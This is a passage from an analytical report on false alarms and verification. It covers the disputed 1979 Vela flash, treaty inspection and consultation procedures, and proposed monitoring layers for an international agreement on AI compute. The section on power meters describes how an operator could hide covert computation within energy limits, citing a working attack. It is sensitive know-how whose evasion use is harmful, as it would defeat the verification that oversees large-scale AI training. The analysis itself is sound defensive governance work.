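The laboratory put the pulse at 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times as strong. It found nothing similar in the 30 days before or after. The White House panel that reviewed the case described the underwater signals as only a few decibels above the noise, and counted 176 signals above background in 156 hours at one station. De Geer and Wright suspect that the laboratory and the panel used data from different stations, or that one used the direct sound and the other the reflection.

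There are other reasons for caution. The pulse was stronger than one from a French test of 35 to 40 kilotons at a similar distance. The laboratory explained this by saying that the French bomb had exploded hundreds of metres up, whereas this one was at or near the surface. The laboratory also relied on a resemblance to French tests over Pacific atolls, but De Geer and Wright concede that the waters around the Prince Edward Islands are not much like an atoll's lagoon.

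The sheep evidence came from a routine programme in which an abattoir in Melbourne sent thyroid glands to Lester Van Middlesworth at the University of Tennessee, who tested them for iodine-131. This product of nuclear fission has a half-life of eight days. Winds from the suspected site would have reached south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on the pastures. But the first suspicious sample dates from 22 October, and he measured it on 12 November, when about one eightieth of any iodine-131 from the explosion would have been left.

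Van Middlesworth at first thought he had found no iodine. He measured the samples again in February 1980, saw that the faint signal had faded, and changed his mind. He then claimed a result 6 standard deviations above background, while a Navy specialist estimated 5 and a government radiation expert estimated 1. In February 1981 all three agreed on 3.1. Random noise would produce a result that high about once in 1,000 measurements, but this figure does not account for other sources of iodine, such as hospitals and reactors. De Geer and Wright examined civilian sources and concluded that a nuclear explosion was the only realistic source of the iodine.

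The wave recorded at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, had the right speed and direction for an explosion near the suspected site. The scientists there never claimed a definite link to an explosion, and the Naval Research Laboratory rejected the link. Investigators also looked at auroras, a weather satellite and radio soundings of the upper atmosphere. If they checked ten such sources, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a coincidental match, they would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one match without any explosion.

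### Why the Ruina panel doubted the flash

In October 1979 the White House science office appointed eight scientists to review the evidence, with Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as chairman. Their main objection to a nuclear explanation concerned the two bhangmeters, one of which was more sensitive than the other. Light from a distant explosion reaches both equally, so whenever one returns to an earlier reading, the other should too. The panel plotted one bhangmeter's readings against the other's for 12 earlier explosions, and in each case the readings followed a narrow curve. The first pulse of the 1979 flash followed the same curve, but the second did not.

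This suggested a source close to the satellite. The sensors were about 30 centimetres apart, so a nearby object could reflect different amounts of sunlight into each. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked debris loose. A few fast fragments would have produced the first pulse, and a slower cloud of debris would have produced the second. The panel cited the space probe Pioneer 10, whose light detector had triggered about a hundred times as often as its impact detector, possibly because small impacts were throwing up debris.

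The panel finished its report on 23 May 1980. It concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion", but did not claim to have proved the meteoroid explanation. Five weeks later, the Naval Research Laboratory sent the White House its full study of the underwater sound. The panel's report, which the White House released in July, still described the supporting evidence as ambiguous or no stronger than noise.

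### The case against the panel

Wright and De Geer argue that stray light could have caused the difference between the sensors. Before a bhangmeter triggers, its electronics cancel out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth. After it triggers, the cancelling stops, and the background rises or falls as the satellite turns. This normally starts to matter after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its 12 comparison curves at the point where the effect began. But tests of Vela 6911 after the flash found background light rising after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2, which is early enough to distort the second pulse.

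They also see physical problems with the meteoroid explanation. Only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels, those next to the sensors, could have sent debris promptly into the sensors' view, and most debris from a solar panel flies straight out from its surface, which would carry it away from the sensors. The flash also differed from the other zoo signals. It lasted 380 milliseconds, while none of the others lasted much more than 300, and none had a first pulse like that of a nuclear test.

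Wright and De Geer made an error in one calculation, however. Of 83 zoo signals, 39 were no brighter than a limit just above the 1979 flash and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two features are independent, the probability that a zoo signal has both is 39/83 × 3/83, or 0.017. Wright and De Geer convert this to one signal in 5,000, or one in almost 1,400 years of sensor operation. But 0.017 is one signal in 59, or one in about 16 years. They seem to have divided by 83 one extra time. The flash's other unusual features would make a match rarer, but nobody has published a figure for all the features combined.

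The nuclear explanation also requires unusual conditions. The first pulse rose more slowly than that of a comparable French test. Computer models can reproduce the slower rise if several tonnes of material surrounded the bomb, as on a barge, but American test data were of little use for checking such models for small explosions. The background light must also have behaved abnormally at the right moment.

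American intelligence agencies thought from the start that a test was likely, and on 22 October 1979 they expressed high confidence that a small nuclear explosion had taken place. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*, report that a CIA-sponsored panel also considered a test likely, and that a senior intelligence official later called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations".

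A nuclear test is now the more widely accepted explanation. Histories often name Israel as responsible, possibly with South African help. But nobody has produced bomb debris, and Wright and De Geer themselves accept that the flash could have been a statistical oddity.

### Two sensors on one satellite

The second bhangmeter's signal was good evidence against some false alarms, since a cosmic ray can trip a single sensor and many zoo signals came from only one. It was much weaker evidence against causes that could affect both sensors, such as debris near the satellite. Counting the two sensors as independent layers would therefore have overstated the case for a test.

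With one-bit reports, both bhangmeters would simply have alarmed, and nobody would have known that their second pulses differed.

Some of the sensors that recorded nothing could not have been expected to detect a test, just as the hydroacoustic stations could not in 2013. Vela 6911 carried a third optical sensor for locating explosions, but the flash was too faint to trigger it. It is less clear whether the other satellites should have detected a test. If one of them had a 20 per cent chance of recording the explosion through cloud at the edge of its view, the lack of a recording multiplies the odds of a test by 0.8. If the chance was 90 per cent, the factor would be 0.1.

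De Geer and Wright explain the lack of airborne debris in a similar way. If a small explosion took place near the sea surface in a storm, rain would have removed most of its debris nearby, and what reached Australia would have been far too dilute for the air samplers there to detect. This is plausible, but a test at sea, in a storm, under cloud and with a heavy barge has a lower prior probability than a test in general, because it is a more specific event. A state that wanted to hide a test might well have chosen the storm and the cloud, which makes this reduction in probability smaller, although De Geer and Wright admit that the weather would have made the test very hard to carry out.

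A finding that a state had secretly tested a bomb would have had serious consequences for American policy on nuclear proliferation. Those consequences may justify a higher threshold for making an accusation, but they do not make a test less probable. The panel's "probably not" was a statement about probability, so its critics are right to judge it on the evidence alone.

### A calculation with contestable inputs

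One panel member said that the panel first put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a nuclear explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/16. If the difference between the sensors accounts for all of the change, and debris near the satellite would always produce such a difference, then the panel must have believed that a real explosion would produce one only about 1 time in 16.

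The 12 earlier explosions could justify a figure close to that. None of them produced a difference, so with a flat starting distribution, the chance that an explosion would produce one is 1 in 14, and the odds of a test fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 7. But those explosions are a fair comparison only if the satellite still behaved as it had years before. If stray light on the ageing satellite would have distorted the readings from one explosion in three, the odds fall only to 4 to 3, and a test remains slightly more likely than not.

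The strength of the underwater sound as evidence depends even more on a disputed number, the rate of similar background signals. Suppose the estimated path length could be wrong by 10 per cent either way. The starting time could then be wrong by 11 minutes either way, which leaves a 22-minute window for a coincidental match. If the panel's background count is right, signals arrived every 53 minutes on average, so the chance of a coincidental match is 34 per cent and the sound's likelihood ratio is at most about 3. If the Naval Research Laboratory is right that no similar signal occurred in 60 days, that chance is below about 1 in 1,300, and the ratio is at least 650 even if only half of such tests would produce the sound. The ratio would be lower if the laboratory defined "similar" after seeing the signal.

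The table combines the evidence for three imagined observers. Apart from the first row, the numbers are judgements informed by these calculations:

| | Sceptic | Middle view | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a test from the flash alone | 1 to 4 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 1 |
| Underwater sound | × 2 | × 10 | × 100 |
| Iodine in sheep | × 1 | × 3 | × 20 |
| No debris, no flash on other satellites | × 0.2 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |
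| Probability of a test | 9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the rows assumes that they are independent. The underwater sound and the iodine probably are, since they involve different instruments and physics. The iodine and the missing debris are not independent, because heavy rain near the explosion would have reduced both the iodine and the debris. The starting odds of 4 to 1 are also debatable. An observer who started at 1 to 10, because secret atmospheric tests are so rare, and otherwise took the middle view would end at 33 per cent.

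The underwater sound affects the result most. If the sceptic accepted the supporter's figure for it and changed nothing else, the sceptic's probability of a test would rise from 9 to 83 per cent. The recordings could settle much of this disagreement, but the Naval Research Laboratory's 300-page report was still classified in 2018. That year, an *Editor's Note* in Science & Global Security called for the release of all the records and a joint international review.

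## When does an alarm become an accusation?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site of a suspected explosion, so the argument over the 1979 flash remained limited to recordings. Under many later treaties, an alarm leads first to a closer look, such as a request for an explanation or a visit by inspectors. Governments decide whether to accuse anyone only after that.

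### A sensitive alarm followed by an inspection

Suppose that every system alarm leads to an inspection, and that the state faces an accusation only if the inspection also finds a violation. Let P_F1 and P_D1 be the probabilities of a system alarm under compliance and under violation, and let q_F and q_D be the probabilities that the inspection then reports a violation. For the whole procedure,

P_F = P_F1 × q_F

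P_D = P_D1 × q_D

This is an AND rule with two members, except that the second one has to work only when the first has alarmed. The first stage can therefore be very sensitive without causing many false accusations. For the six-layer example, with q_D = 0.9 and q_F = 0.01, the results are:

| First stage | Complying site-years inspected | P_F | P_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 11.4% | 0.11% | 89.6% |
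| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 0.006% | 86.3% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.015% | 0.00015% | 73.9% |

OR followed by an inspection produces a fifth as many false accusations as 2-of-6 alone. If one site-year in 100 contains a violation, 89 per cent of the accusations it produces are correct, compared with 63 per cent for 2-of-6 alone. But it detects fewer violations, because inspectors detect only 90 per cent of the violations at the sites they visit, whatever rule is used in the first stage. Over ten years, 200 complying sites would also trigger about 228 inspections, about two of which would lead to a false accusation.

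The extra inspections under OR may not be worth making. At one violation per 100 site-years, OR needs about 325 more inspections than 2-of-6 for each additional violation it catches. If only one layer can detect the violation, that number falls to about 22, and OR catches 57 per cent of violations while 2-of-6 catches 5 per cent. The extra inspections therefore help most where the layers monitor different things, which is also where a counting rule such as 2-of-6 performs worst.

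These figures assume that the inspection's errors are independent of the first stage's. If a tenth of false alarms come from a mistake in the state's declaration, and inspectors working from the same declaration confirm half of those, P_F rises to 0.67 per cent, which is worse than 2-of-6 with no inspection. Delay can also give a violator time to clean up. If q_D falls to 0.5 as a result, the procedure catches only half of all violations.

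### Measuring the inventory again

Nuclear safeguards also work in two stages, since a material balance outside its limits leads to a closer look. One obvious check is to measure the inventory again before drawing a conclusion.

A second measurement is less useful for ruling out false alarms when it repeats more of the first one's error. Suppose an alarm is raised only when an apparent loss exceeds two standard deviations. If the two measurements have independent errors, the second also exceeds the limit in 2.3 per cent of false alarms. This rises to 18 per cent if half of the error variance comes from a source that affects both, such as a badly calibrated scale, and to 59 per cent if nine tenths does.

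A balance starts with the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the closing stock. By the time of an alarm, usually only the closing stock is still there to measure again, so remeasuring leaves much of the error in place. At the Buffalo plant, most of the error came from measuring what had passed through, so weighing the stock again would have cleared up few false alarms. The inspectors would have needed other evidence, such as seals or the records of each transfer.

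### Who can order an inspection

Many treaties require political approval for a closer look inside a state's territory. A council vote is itself a fusion rule, since each member reports yes or no and the treaty sets how many votes are enough. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires a positive vote for an inspection to go ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows a *challenge inspection*, which a member can request at any site in another member's territory, unless the council votes to stop it.

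| | Test ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 51 | 41 |
| Rule | At least 30 must vote for the inspection | Three quarters of all members, or 31, must vote against it to stop it |
| Time limit after the request | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Effect of abstaining | Same as voting no | Same as voting yes |
| Members needed to stop it | 22 | 31 |

Under both treaties, the requesting state and the suspected state have no vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may block an inspection request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. They cannot block a request if 11 members are absent from the meeting, whereas under the test ban treaty they cannot approve one if 22 are absent.

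A council vote adds a third factor to the formulas. P_F is multiplied by v_F, the probability that the council approves an inspection under compliance, and P_D by v_D, the probability that it approves one under violation. A council that weighed the evidence well would have a high v_D and a low v_F. If members vote with their allies whatever the evidence, the two are equal. With both at 50 per cent, OR followed by an inspection catches 45 per cent of violations instead of 90. False accusations also halve, but each accusation is no more credible than before. A state with many allies on the council knows that its v_D is lower than average.

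The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty makes it harder to start an inspection than to continue one. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection continues only if two thirds of the members vote to continue it.

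Both treaties also provide for a step cheaper than inspection, a direct request for clarification. The state that receives it has 48 hours to answer under the test ban and 10 days under the chemical treaty. Suppose explanations clear 80 per cent of false alarms but also wrongly clear 5 per cent of violators. Adding this step between the OR rule and the inspection then cuts the share of complying site-years that need an inspection from 11.4 to 2.3 per cent and lowers P_D from 90 to 85 per cent.

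Neither inspection procedure has a record that could test these rules. The test ban is not in force, so no inspection has been put to a vote. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, although the rule makes one very hard to block. A US-led coalition launched airstrikes a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

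Making an inspection easy to approve does not help if nobody is willing to request one. Naming a state in a request is close to accusing it, and the requester also risks the inspectors finding nothing. With the figures used here, a government that was 90 per cent sure of a violation should be only 48 per cent sure after such a result. A government that has already made up its mind may well prefer not to ask for an inspection.

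With an automatic trigger, no state would have to act as accuser. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, and gives credit for inspections that a state cannot delay or reject. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (54). Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the scores rate a treaty's provisions, not how well it worked. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 over a missile that inspectors by then had no right to examine.

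### Commissions that meet in private

Under the American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia, each side judges the evidence for itself, then takes its questions to a joint commission. There is no council or neutral inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972. It had one commissioner from each side, met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept its proceedings private. Its mandate covered possible violations as well as "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could raise a question without alleging a breach.

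Such a commission cannot outvote anyone. It settles a question only if both members agree, and one of them represents the suspect.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of a dispute over missile silos. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building silos of a new design at several launch sites. If they were for missiles, they broke a 1972 agreement that banned new land-based launchers. The Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. The satellite pictures had shown the construction accurately, so more of the same kind would not have helped much. Further intelligence on how the silos were used, together with discussions in 1975 and 1976, settled the question. The United States concluded that the Soviet explanation was true and closed the matter early in 1977.

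Other questions ended without a finding. The United States suspected that the Soviet Union had tested an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union denied it, and the activity stopped shortly after the United States raised the issue. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States put over its silos during construction. The United States said the shelters were for bad weather, cut their size by almost half, and stopped using them in 1979. A commission can remove the cause of an alarm without deciding whether there was a violation, and that may be enough for a treaty to survive.

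The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, which ended the INF Treaty, is the clearest failure. Podvig and Woolf (2019) trace it in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but it did not allow that missile to be put on a road-mobile launcher afterwards. The United States believed that Russia had done this with the 9M729. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests used a different missile.

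The two sides never agreed on the basic facts. The United States raised its concern in 2013 and made a public accusation in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged violation publicly a year later. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but not with Russia. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so there was no second stage to check the alarm. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing, which would make this a correct alarm that the procedure could not resolve.

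They also describe a case in which a commission cleared what looked like a real breach. The START treaty barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type had to look different to inspectors, and this one did not, so the two sides agreed that its container would carry a red-painted box. The change let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have, but Washington chose not to object. In the two-stage formula, agreements like this one lower q_D.

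The dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, ended differently. The treaty on missile defences did not allow the radar at that location, and the United States raised it in the commission in 1983. The commission never settled the matter, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar, largely because he wanted further arms treaties. Podvig and Woolf conclude that political commitment matters more than procedure. The cases support this, although the clarity of the American complaint also helped in the Krasnoyarsk case. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but both sides understood the American objection.

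### Do frequent queries build trust or wear it down?

Under the OR rule, 200 complying sites produce a false alarm about every 16 days. One view is that this rate is healthy if each alarm leads only to a quiet question. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, urged the government, in remarks to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to raise questions as soon as it had its facts straight, because delay adds suspicion and might tempt the other side to test how much it can get away with. He said privacy allowed the two sides to clarify an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation. A state that answers questions every month also has less reason to treat the next one as an insult.

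The opposing view is that repeated queries damage a treaty even when they are justified. Officials who have seen 20 harmless alarms may not look hard at the 21st. States can also use queries as a weapon. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations of Soviet cheating between 1981 and 1985 made it harder for the commission to resolve those allegations.

The evidence is case histories, most of which fit either view. The United States took eight compliance issues to the commission in the 1970s, and the agreements survived. But the favourable account comes from two commissioners who testified while the Senate was considering a new treaty that relied on their commission. Relations between the two countries were also better for much of the 1970s than in the early 1980s, which could explain both the quieter tone and the better results.

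START's record is also mixed. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* reports that several long-standing disputes were still open in the treaty's commission when it expired, and that the two sides then dropped them. The State Department said that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits throughout. Open questions evidently did not wreck START, but a sceptic could answer that when both sides eventually drop a question, they learn that questions do not matter.

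Nuclear safeguards offer some support for frequent checks. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that makes such visits less politically difficult. He finds no known major failure of that system, whereas the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The newer system also gives inspectors wider access and more information, so the frequency of visits may not explain its better record.

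On balance, the cases suggest that publicity does more harm than the number of queries. The silo question stayed open for about four years in private without threatening the agreement. In the INF case, the public accusation came two years before the commission's first meeting on the subject, and by then a Russian admission would have been a public defeat. But privacy also lets two governments agree to overlook a breach, as they may have done over the RS-24.

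### Penalties for abusive requests

Both multilateral treaties have provisions to discourage requests meant only to harass. Under the test ban, if the council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Under the chemical treaty, which is milder, the council considers whether a state that made an abusive request should bear some of the cost.

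Penalising a state whenever an inspection it requested found nothing would punish honest states. With one violation per 100 site-years, about 92 per cent of inspections after an OR alarm and about 43 per cent after a 2-of-6 alarm would find nothing. Both treaties avoid this problem by having the council consider separately whether there was a violation and whether the requester abused its right. The test ban also requires a request to rest on data from the monitoring network, technical information that a state has gathered lawfully, or both. This lets the council judge the basis for the request as well as the outcome, but it seems to rule out a request based only on an informant's word.

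The council that votes on the inspection also decides whether the request was abusive. If its members vote by alliance, they may penalize a state with few allies for a reasonable request and let well-connected states make bad ones without penalty. A fine is unlikely to deter a rich government, so losing the right to request inspections is probably the stronger threat.

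## What rule would an international agreement on AI need?

The running example took its six layers from a plan by Baker and colleagues for checking rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Under the plan, companies would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they run on them. Each layer would then check those declarations in its own way:

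| Layer | How it would check |
|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips run only approved system software and sign a record of what they computed |
| Network taps | Devices log a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers check whether the declared work accounts for it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees make regular visits to an office that inspectors secure, where they can report in private |
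| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without needing the state's cooperation |

### Four claims, and the weakest one

Baker and colleagues divide the task into *subgoals*, each of which is a claim to verify:

- the chips did the work that the company declared
- that work complies with the rules
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
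- the state has no hidden clusters

If all four claims are true, the state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. But a violator needs only one false claim to go undetected, and would choose the one that inspectors are least likely to catch. The system's detection probability is therefore roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Baker and colleagues note that this estimate does not cover a state that splits its violation into small pieces across several subgoals.

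A complete layer has one check for each of the four subgoals, so six layers have 24 checks. Suppose each check has the running example's yearly rates, a p_F of 0.02 and a p_D of 0.6. Under a 2-of-6 rule, P_F is 0.57 per cent for each subgoal and 2.3 per cent for the four together. If all six layers work for every subgoal, P_D is 96 per cent. But a violator will hide a cluster, and if only the three personnel-based layers can find it, the rule in effect becomes 2-of-3 and catches it 65 per cent of the time. A seventh layer that checked only declared work would add false alarms and leave that 65 per cent unchanged.

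The two alarms should also concern the same subgoal. If the central body counted any two alarms among the 24 checks, P_F would rise from 2.3 to 8.3 per cent, while P_D would rise by only about one percentage point.

The site-year is the wrong unit for hidden clusters because they are not at monitored sites, so inspectors have to search a whole country for them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and argue that this search will be the first part of verification to fail as violations need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings and can be confused with more of them. If analysts screened 10,000 buildings a year and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they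 would have ten false leads a year to follow.

### What could cause a false alarm

Every layer can raise an alarm for innocent reasons, which are easier to list than to measure. A failed chip could leave a gap in its signed record. A network tap could misclassify traffic rerouted around a broken link as undeclared work. Re-running declared work can give slightly different results on different machines, as in the leak-detection tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, so this check has to allow for small differences.

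Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has recognised AI training from data such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. The figure also combines false alarms with misses. If the software misjudged 5 per cent of innocent jobs, a site that ran 100 such jobs a year would produce five false alarms. Power use alone is less informative, because climate simulations and financial models can draw as much power as AI training. Ansari writes that no published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

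Whistleblower programmes that offer financial rewards may encourage false allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. This should discourage made-up reports, but it may also discourage honest employees whose evidence is hard to confirm. In interviews, truthful people may contradict each other because they remember events differently.

Intelligence agencies may notice that chips are missing from a state's declarations, but this is weak evidence while so many chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies and another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

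### What a power meter cannot rule out

The same power meter can produce many false alarms or none, depending on what inspectors assume about honest operators. Baker and colleagues describe a strict method that assumes the operator uses its chips very efficiently. A cheat then gains nothing by being more efficient than expected, but an honest operator that is less efficient cannot account for all its power use. If inspectors assume that chips reach 50 per cent of their theoretical speed and an honest company's chips reach 40 per cent, a fifth of the expected work will be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies become more efficient.

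*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. Its alarm goes off only if a chip uses more energy than an honest operator could have needed for the declared work. This rules out false alarms by design, and the paper calculates how much hidden work this alarm lets through.

The weakness is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and even with the numbers themselves. An operator can do the declared work in the cheapest way and spend the saved energy on hidden work, as long as the chip has time left for it. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work is at most the smaller of

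2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

in units of the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. The first expression is the energy limit. The 2.14 comes from uncertainty about the energy cost of declared operations, and the 0.26 from uncertainty about what the chip draws when idle. The second expression is the time limit, with a factor of 2 because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden work is 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to more than the whole declared capacity of the chip.

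This is an upper bound, and perhaps no real schedule reaches it. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a working attack that hid 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

To lower the bound to 0.059, inspectors would have to re-run the declared work on similar hardware, know the chip's clock speed, and rule out that the chip had started cold. They would also have to assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI calculations whose energy use Kimpson and colleagues measured. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 1.

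All these figures assume that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work took place. They come from one model of chip, Nvidia's A100, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a data centre. If they carried over, a cluster of 10,000 chips could hide the work of about 590 chips even at the lowest bound.

In a fusion rule, this meter has a p_F of zero, and a p_D of zero against any violation that stays within its limit. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of compliance. A lower alarm threshold would catch more violations, but estimating its false alarm rate would require measuring how often compliant work comes close to the limit.

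### Which layers could work soon

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now. Baker and colleagues consider the personnel-based layers the most readily available, though they say the reliability of these layers is unclear.

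An early agreement might therefore combine the three personnel-based layers with a rough power check. With the running example's rates, requiring alarms from at least two of the four layers catches 82 per cent of violations. If a violation is too small for the power check to detect, two of the other three layers must raise an alarm, which happens about 65 per cent of the time.

### Are the layers "largely independent"?

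The layers collect evidence in very different ways, but several rely on the same declarations to interpret it. One honest mistake in a declaration could therefore set off alarms from chip features, network taps and analog sensors. Whistleblower programmes may also ask employees to check those declarations.

The analysis clusters that the taps and sensors may share could also give the sensors and the chip features a common weakness. Inspectors may want to run a declared job on these clusters, using the same kind of chip as the state, to work out how much power the job should use. A flaw hidden in that chip's design could then cause errors in both the chip features and the power analysis. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest cross-checks, such as converting the state's programs to run on the inspectors' own hardware.

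Suppliers overlap as well. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. The strongest network taps would require changes to networking hardware that chipmakers sometimes package with the AI chips, so the first two layers could come from the same company.

For now, the personnel-based layers can draw on a large staff. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If AI systems take over more of this work, fewer people will know what a company is doing, and all three layers will weaken together.

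Some dependence between layers helps the inspectors, however. A state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers, and any of them could report it. An attempt to defeat one layer can therefore set off another, and a calculation that assumes the layers are independent leaves this out.

### Matching the response to the evidence

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose five responses of increasing severity. Inspectors could request clarification. They could then carry out a focused investigation, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff at the suspect site. They could also get more intrusive access, such as running tests that output more than yes or no, or reading the company's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters as a precaution. Finally, the parties could impose part of a penalty, to deter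 a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

Each response can have its own fusion rule and error budget. Take 200 declared sites, spread evenly over 20 states. Six layers check the first three claims at every site, and the three personnel-based layers look for hidden clusters in each state. Assume that the layers are independent and have the usual rates. Suppose also that explanations clear 80 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of real ones, and that a focused investigation clears the same shares of the cases that remain. The triggers and limits here are invented:

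| Response | Trigger | Limit on unwarranted uses | Expected unwarranted uses | Violations at declared sites that trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any layer | 100 a year | 70 a year | 99.6% |
| Focused investigation | Two layers on the same claim about a site, or one on a hidden cluster, if the explanation fails | 1 a year | 0.92 a year | 91% |
| More intrusive access | The investigation does not clear the state | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 5.4 years | 87% |
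| Precautionary pause | Three layers on the same claim about a site, if the explanation fails | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 54 years | 78% |
| Partial penalty | A second case of intrusive access in the same state within five years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 119 years | 75% after two years of violations |

The figure for investigations, 0.92 a year, is the number of false alarms from two sources that remain after explanations. The first source is the 600 claims about sites to check each year. Each has a 0.57 per cent chance of a false double alarm, which gives 3.4 a year, and explanations clear 80 per cent of these, leaving 0.68. The second is the search for hidden clusters, which uses an OR rule over three layers and raises a false alarm in 5.9 per cent of state-years. Over 20 states that is 1.2 alarms a year, or 0.24 after explanations.

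The OR rule is worth its false alarms here because hidden clusters are the weakest subgoal. Under this rule, 84 per cent of hidden clusters lead to intrusive access, close to the 87 per cent for violations at declared sites. If the treaty required two of the three layers to alarm, the figure would drop to 58 per cent, and the only benefit would be about one fewer unwarranted investigation every four years. The 84 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because a state could entrust the cluster to a small, carefully vetted team. If that cut each layer's p_D to 0.2, only 44 per cent of hidden clusters would lead to intrusive access.

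A pause can stop a violation at a declared cluster, but nobody can order a state to switch off a cluster that hasn't been found.

The low rate of unwarranted pauses also depends on the layers raising false alarms independently. If mistaken declarations set off all six layers at 1 per cent of sites each year, and explanations cleared the usual 80 per cent of these cases, an unwarranted pause would occur about every two and a half years instead of every 54. The treaty could guard against this by requiring at least one of the three alarms to come from evidence that does not rely on the declaration, such as intelligence about what the cluster is doing.

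### How many unwarranted pauses are too many?

The main disagreement about tolerance for false alarms concerns pauses, because a request for clarification is a small burden. People who expect fast and dangerous progress in AI have good reason to want early pauses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, and calls for monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge automatically, so that inspectors don't have to wait for a state willing to accuse another. They don't specify how sensitive the trigger should be.

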